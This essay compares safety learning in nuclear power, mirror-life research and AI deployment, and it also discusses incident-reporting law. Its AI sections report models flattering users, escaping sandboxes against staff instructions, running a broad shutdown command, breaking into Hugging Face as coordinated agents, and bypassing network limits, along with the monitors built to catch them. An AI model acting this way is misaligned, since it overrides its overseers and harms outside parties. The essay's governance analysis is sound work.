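Engineers could run small tests, but it was hard to know what the results meant for a full-size reactor. In experiments in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, steam in a small model blew away most of the emergency cooling water before it could reach the core. Critics saw a dangerous flaw, and the industry replied that the model was too small to represent a real reactor. In December 1978 the government began testing a purpose-built 50-megawatt reactor by suddenly letting out its water. The first test simulated a break in the largest pipe, which engineers worried about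 most, and the emergency cooling worked better than the calculations had predicted.

The accident at Three Mile Island, less than four months later, began with a small leak of water through a valve that had stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Because of a misleading reading on another instrument, they thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation got out.

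The precautions therefore worked in an accident that their designers hadn't expected, which is the best argument for building a barrier that doesn't depend on knowing an accident's cause. But analysts had missed the combination of a common fault and a confusing display, and news of a similar problem at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

### Peer review in private

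The American utilities had learned that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them. In December 1979 they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

Every year or two, INPO sends a team of engineers, some borrowed from other utilities, to watch a plant operate for a couple of weeks. The team writes a confidential report and grades the plant. INPO also circulates accounts of equipment failures and mistakes so that other plants can check for the same problems. At a yearly meeting, the chief executives hear how the plants compare. A poor grade can raise a utility's insurance premium, but Rees thought embarrassment in front of other executives was especially powerful.

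The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how this works and how slow it can be. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the utility's board of directors, and within months the company's top two executives had left.

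Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. INPO deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its rules and utilities retrained their operators over the same period. Shutdowns also measure everyday reliability, which is a poor guide to the risk of the largest accidents. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than a centimetre of steel to hold in the pressure. INPO's reviewers and the government's inspectors had both missed it.

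INPO keeps its reports secret, as NASA removes pilots' names, so that people will keep speaking openly. A campaign group sued to see INPO reports that the NRC held. INPO argued that utilities would be less candid if the public could read them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them.

INPO's scheme is good evidence that an industry can learn without open exposure, but not that it would do so if left entirely alone. The utilities acted because the accident at Three Mile Island had been so public, and INPO's criticism carried more weight because a regulator that could close plants backed it. People who live near a reactor also have to trust a grade they can't see.

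### Chernobyl and warnings that stayed secret

The Soviet RBMK reactor, the type used at Chernobyl, had two serious flaws. At low power, the reaction sped up when the cooling water turned to steam. The control rods, which are supposed to slow the reaction, had graphite sections that could briefly speed it up in part of the core if the rods went in from their highest position.

Soviet specialists had seen signs of both. In 1975 a reactor of this type near Leningrad had a power surge that damaged some of its fuel, but the authorities kept it secret, and operators at other plants learned little or nothing about it. In 1983 tests on a new reactor in Lithuania revealed the problem with the control rods. According to a 1992 report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the designers told other plants that they would correct the problem but made no changes, and the precautions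 they recommended didn't reach the operating instructions. Many specialists apparently thought that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

On the night of 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl broke the rules by running a safety test at very low power with nearly all the control rods withdrawn. When they pressed the shutdown button, the rods went in and the power surged. The reactor exploded, and it had no containment building like those in the West.

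The secrecy continued after the accident. The authorities took about a day and a half to evacuate the nearest town, and announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Many children nearby went on drinking contaminated milk. By 2005 doctors had found more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people in the affected areas who had been under 18 at the time. The milk probably caused a large share of these cancers, though few were fatal. Poland, which had worked out the danger from its own measurements, gave protective iodine to about ten million children within days.

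Secrecy alone didn't cause the explosion. The designers knew about the flaws, and publishing them might have changed nothing in a country where nobody could sue the ministry or vote it out. But operators who knew that the shutdown button could raise the power would have had a strong reason to avoid the conditions in which it did. At a meeting in Vienna four months later, Soviet officials mostly blamed the operators, and Western experts largely accepted their account. The 1992 report corrected it by putting much more weight on the design.

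INPO and the Soviet ministry both kept their reports from the public, but the Soviet system often also kept them from people running similar reactors, which INPO made sure not to do. In 1989 nuclear operators from around the world, including the Soviet Union, set up an association that does confidential peer reviews much like INPO's.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins and DNA from only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would be a cell made entirely from the reversed versions. Nobody has made one yet. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against doing so.

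Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do the viruses that keep bacteria in check. The scientists feared that a mirror bacterium could evade many of these defences at once, infect people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies. They thought making one was at least a decade away. Their warning is hard to dismiss because some of them had hoped to build mirror cells themselves and so had something to lose.

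Sceptics say that a mirror bacterium might starve, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness, and that immune systems might cope better than the warning suggests. Others worry that a ban on something so distant would discourage useful work on mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. The 38 scientists supported work on these molecules. They asked only that researchers not build a whole mirror organism, or try to, without strong evidence that it would be safe.

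The Asilomar method doesn't transfer easily to mirror bacteria. Its barriers didn't have to be perfect because K-12 would die if it escaped, but if a mirror bacterium could survive outside, one escape might be enough. If each laboratory had a 0.1% chance of an escape each year, fifty laboratories working for twenty years would have about a 63% chance of at least one (1 − 0.999^1000).

Wildavsky's complaint that people can theorize endless disasters applies more to mirror life than it did to ozone, because there is nothing in the air to measure. But parts of the theory can be tested, as the steps of Molina and Rowland's could. Researchers can study how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, which can't reproduce, without making anything alive. Reassuring results would weaken the case for a ban, although the reactions over Antarctica that the ozone theory missed show that a theory can pass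 tests of its parts and still be badly wrong about the size of the danger.

In February 2025, at a meeting marking fifty years since Asilomar, many participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life. Scientists met in Paris that June to discuss the risks, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. These recommendations have no legal force. Much of the argument since has been about which intermediate steps researchers should also avoid. Each step is harmless in itself, and some would be useful in medicine, but each one published leaves less work for anyone who later tries to build a whole mirror cell.

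## What public release has taught about AI systems

Nobody has built a mirror cell, so scientists can still choose how much to publish about making one. AI companies have already released their systems to hundreds of millions of people, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defends such releases as a way to make later systems safer.

### OpenAI's argument and its premise

In 2023 OpenAI published its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than people. It wanted to release a series of increasingly powerful systems and learn from running each one. The company wrote that planning without experience was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It also argued that a gradual transition would let people and governments adapt while the stakes were fairly low. It hoped to minimise situations with only "one shot to get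 it right".

Bostrom argued that people can't use trial and error on a catastrophe that nobody survives. Releasing weaker versions of AI systems first may answer his argument, because it replaces one enormous trial with many small ones. But the small trials help only if developers can learn about strong systems from the failures of weak ones.

In March 2025, OpenAI said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, in which case developers could prepare only by practicing on weak systems as if they were dangerous. It now expected steady progress, in which developers learn how to make the next system safe by studying the current one.

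OpenAI never promised to release everything. In the 2025 statement, it listed what it might do if a model's risks became unacceptable, such as testing the model in secure settings, limiting it to trusted users, or releasing its outputs but not the model itself.

In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, argued that the future will be safer if power over AI is widely spread, so that more people can help society prepare for disruption and recover from it. This wider argument is separate from the one about feedback. A developer could learn a great deal from a trial with a thousand users without spreading any power, and a product's faults could go unnoticed even if it spread power to everyone.

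Altman and Pachocki compare AI with cars, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. The comparison is fair, but American drivers died for decades before Congress passed a national vehicle safety law in 1966. Kroll, Smart and colleagues recall in *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) that the car industry promoted the view that crashes were isolated cases of human recklessness, which Ralph Nader challenged in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Society had time to make this mistake because each crash hurt only a few people.

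### GPT-2 and the size of the steps

OpenAI cites GPT-2, a text-writing model it announced in February 2019, as an example of excessive caution. It withheld the full model at first for fear of misuse, then released four versions of increasing size, ending with the full model in November. It reported no strong evidence of misuse by then. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI attributed this caution to its earlier belief that AI would advance in a sudden leap.

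Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research and took part in the GPT-2 decision, objected publicly. According to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he said nobody had based the decision on a belief in sudden progress. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one, which he considered entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He worried that the new account would put the burden of proof on anyone who urged caution, so the company would keep releasing models unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

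Brundage's account matches the record, but the lack of misuse doesn't settle whether the caution was excessive. GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much harm, but OpenAI was more confident of this in November than in February, partly because it had released the smaller versions first.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made a different objection in the same article. He thinks iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little between them, and he doubts that OpenAI's successive systems will be that similar. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepts that progress may be gradual overall but argues that safety measures can still stop working from one model to the next.

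OpenAI has conceded parts of this. In 2023 it wrote that an AI able to speed up its own development could cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and in 2025 it wrote that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In September 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, announced support for several safety bills, including some the company had previously declined to endorse. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), he attributed the change to the "recent jump in capabilities".

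Progress can also be smooth by one measure and abrupt by another. A model's test scores might rise by a few points a year, while a new behaviour appears as soon as the model can work unsupervised for a whole day. Kroll and colleagues describe a mistake of this kind at Boeing, which argued that the software behind the 737 MAX crashes had already performed well in a military tanker, even though the MAX version differed in important ways.

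### The case for resilience

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour wide access, but for other reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a technology like electricity, which spreads slowly and stays under human control. They think people can't identify most of its risks before using it.

The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already recognised the problem. More tests on the records the company had used would have kept producing good results.

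They prefer resilience to nonproliferation, their term for limiting how many people can get powerful AI. Limits are hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build good models is already widespread. Limits also leave a few companies supplying everyone, so a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it, and only those companies' researchers could study the model in depth. Their alternatives include early warning systems, duties to report harm, whistleblower protection and wide access to AI for people defending computer systems.

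This resembles Wildavsky's preference for recovery over prevention, but with more preparation beforehand. Like him, Narayanan and Kapoor are willing to make exceptions. They admit that some of their measures, including releasing open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change course.

Some researchers' optimism about AI depends on organisations trying it in low-stakes settings before trusting it with more. They point out that driverless cars took two decades to develop because safety limited how much developers could expand testing in each round. But nothing has forced chatbot makers to proceed that slowly, and OpenAI can change ChatGPT for all its users within days.

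### The flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Users soon noticed that the new version flattered them excessively, and they posted examples of it praising plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and most users had the older version back about a day later.

OpenAI then published an unusually detailed explanation. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. It had no test for flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. It promised to add tests for flattery and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block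 a release.

This is good evidence that public release can expose a fault and lead to a lasting correction. It also shows that chatbots can be easier to correct than cars. A recalled car stays faulty until its owner takes it in for repair, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for everyone at once. The company loses that ability if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone can keep a copy.

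The evidence that the public was needed is weaker. Like GM's engineers, OpenAI's testers had already noticed something wrong, and better judgement inside the company could have stopped the update.

GPT-4o's flattery was also unusually easy to see. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that the most important failures of AI in everyday use are plausible and gradual, and that they weaken people's ability to notice mistakes. Someone who gets fifty good answers may stop checking and then miss the one that is dangerously wrong. They offer this as a framework and have no new data on how often it happens. But if they are right, AI's common harms may resemble the heart attacks caused by rofecoxib, which doctors could not tell apart from ordinary ones. A chatbot that flattered people a little less might have stayed in use for years.

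### Learning from failures in limited use

OpenAI's most detailed case for its method is the report *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). OpenAI writes that its staff had been using an unreleased model that could work on a problem alone for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it.

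In one case, OpenAI staff had told a model to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted them there. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI quickly removed the post, but other people had already seen it, so the company could not take the information back. Six later record-setting entries on the same benchmark credit the method, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

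OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows everything a model does in a session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI then restored limited access.

The original tests could miss such a problem because a small hourly risk adds up over long tasks. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking out of its limits in each hour of work. Fifty one-hour tests would have a 95% chance of finding nothing (0.999^50), but over fifty tasks of 100 hours each, the chance of at least one breakout is over 99%. OpenAI also found that its models forgot instructions as tasks got longer, so the real risk per hour probably rises during long tasks.

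OpenAI cites this experience as support for iterative deployment, and it does show that use can reveal problems that tests miss. But the users were the company's own staff, so this wasn't open exposure. The method is closer to the Wright brothers' gliders and the NIH's rules for gene splicing, which kept errors small while people learned from them.

The public also has to rely on OpenAI's own account of how well the corrections worked. The company replayed a "small set" of cases and gave no numbers. It judged every failure the monitor missed to be low severity, including one in which the model issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on that machine, and which failed only because it timed out.

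### Harm before release

OpenAI published that report on the day it concluded that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company whose site lets developers share AI models and data. The agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got in between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone knew who was responsible.

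The models were taking a test of hacking ability inside OpenAI. The company's first statement, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, names them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking requests so that it could measure their abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems.

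METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

Supporters and critics of openness both cited the incident as evidence for their views. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said it proved that AI safety would be solved "in the open", with wide access for defenders. Leicht is more careful in *Locked Down*. He observes that the worst incidents have come from inside the most safety-conscious organisations. He thinks it would be dishonest to use this as an argument for wide release, though he is tempted to, because for now only those organisations have such capable models. Once careless developers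 and criminals have them too, they will have incidents of their own.

Leicht's caution seems right, and the problem resembles counting crashes without counting miles driven. But the intrusion does undermine the simpler idea that a model can't harm the public until its developer releases it. Keeping this model private didn't protect Hugging Face, whose safety depended on how well OpenAI had contained it.

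OpenAI also had some warning of the incident, since by its own account staff had seen a long-running model search for ways out of its sandbox weeks before the attack. Different teams or models may have been involved, but people inside the company knew of the general hazard when it ran a large hacking test with reduced safeguards. Kroll and colleagues find the same pattern in earlier disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where people had recognised the danger but organisations had failed to act on it. If the researchers are right, OpenAI had the feedback but responded to it weakly.

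Feedback sometimes came late. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents accessed an Australian Medicare portal, and the company learned of it only in August. In two months, software can repeat a mistake thousands of times before its developer notices and corrects it.

Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that a system that broke rules to pursue its goals would face "immediate shutdown and redesign". OpenAI said in its newsletter that it had slowed the scaling of some of its most advanced training runs. It paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The shutdown was short, and on 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

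On 9 September Lehane listed stronger isolation for research systems among OpenAI's new safeguards. Eleven days later, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Its containment had failed again, but the quick response suggests that its monitoring had improved since the summer.

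### Developers who hold back

AI companies have begun to restrict their most capable models. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview mainly so that defenders could fix software flaws before attackers found them. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk on its own scale. It released the model but, according to Axios, gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities.

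In Swire's terms, this is sharing with a trusted group. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", in which people who protect computer systems have a temporary advantage. The policy depends on that advantage lasting long enough for them to fix the flaws they find, but many owners install patches slowly.

Restricted release also changes what a developer can learn. A few hundred security specialists will report serious flaws better than millions of ordinary users, but ordinary users are more likely to reveal problems nobody thought to look for, as GPT-4o's users did. People without access can't check the developer's claims.

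In September 2026 OpenAI went further and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The tests worked, and OpenAI acted on the results despite the cost. But if a company mainly learns from each release how to make the next one safe, the successor to a model already in use should have been easier to control. One shelved model is weak evidence, and the version number may understate how much had changed, but the case fits Trager's doubt better than OpenAI's premise.

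The US government, as well as companies, can decide who gets access to AI systems. Hashim, in *Government control of AI has begun*, writes that it may have had to make such a decision for the first time, and complains that it can't keep improvising. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary framework for testing companies' advanced models and giving the government early access to them.

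### Who records what goes wrong

Aviation's reporting system inspired the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor started with support from an industry and research partnership. The public database records alleged harms and near harms involving AI, such as a security robot that drove away homeless people and an eating disorder helpline's chatbot that recommended dieting. Anyone can submit a case, and volunteer editors review it.

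*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025, together with 4,743 related reports. The database has no investigators, and nearly all its information came from news and trade media, which rarely explain a technical failure well enough for another developer to avoid it. Editors had tried to fill the gap by recording public responses from the companies involved, but only 48 incidents had one. Since that effort began in 2023, 5.8% of new incidents have received a response.

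In 2018 an automated test car killed a pedestrian, the first such death. Carl Macrae, whose analysis Richards and colleagues mention, later identified 24 separate sources of risk behind it. He could do so because public agencies investigate transport accidents and had published detailed reports on this one. Few other AI failures have comparable public reports.

The number of incidents can't measure how dangerous AI is, because the entries come from the press. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the database contains whatever journalists considered news. A fake video of a celebrity gets several articles, while a benefits office that wrongly rejects applicants for a year may get none. The database has the same weaknesses as spontaneous reports about medicines, but no regulator follows up its entries with a trial or a search of health records.

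Richards and colleagues also found that identifying who was responsible didn't make a response more likely. Many incidents involving large technology companies drew few or no formal responses, while anonymous fake videos seemed to produce the strongest demands for new laws. The researchers warn that their sample is biased, so these are patterns in what the press covers.

### What the law requires developers to report

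Legislators have begun to require reports from the companies themselves. The main duties that apply to developers of the most capable models are:

| Law | What the developer must do | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
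| New York's RAISE Act | Report safety incidents to the state | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

A voluntary EU code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, makes the European deadline more specific by giving developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, and ten for a death. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers. According to The National Law Review, the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028. Most businesses that only use AI therefore don't yet have to report anything under the Act.

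These laws target severe harm. California's definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risks that have caused harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. It is doubtful whether the Hugging Face intrusion would count, since nobody was injured and it happened during a test of hacking. The law would therefore cover the equivalent of aviation crashes but miss most near misses.

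Lehane proposes requiring companies to notify any organisation whose security their models breach, including during development and testing. He also backs mandatory national rules, after years in which the industry relied mainly on voluntary commitments. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes building those rules on the state laws. It would also make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, the main institution for the safety of advanced AI.

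Collecting reports is easier than finding out what happened. In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), but Congress has not created one. The bills that Lehane endorsed in September would set standards for independent assessors and auditors in California. Assessors mostly examine a company before something goes wrong, whereas the NTSB investigates accidents after they happen.

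METR's report on the Hugging Face intrusion is the closest AI has come to an independent accident investigation. It gave the public a second account of what the agents had done, by people who don't work for OpenAI. But while the NTSB can subpoena an airline after a crash, METR has no legal power to demand records or interview staff, so it could see only what OpenAI agreed to show it.
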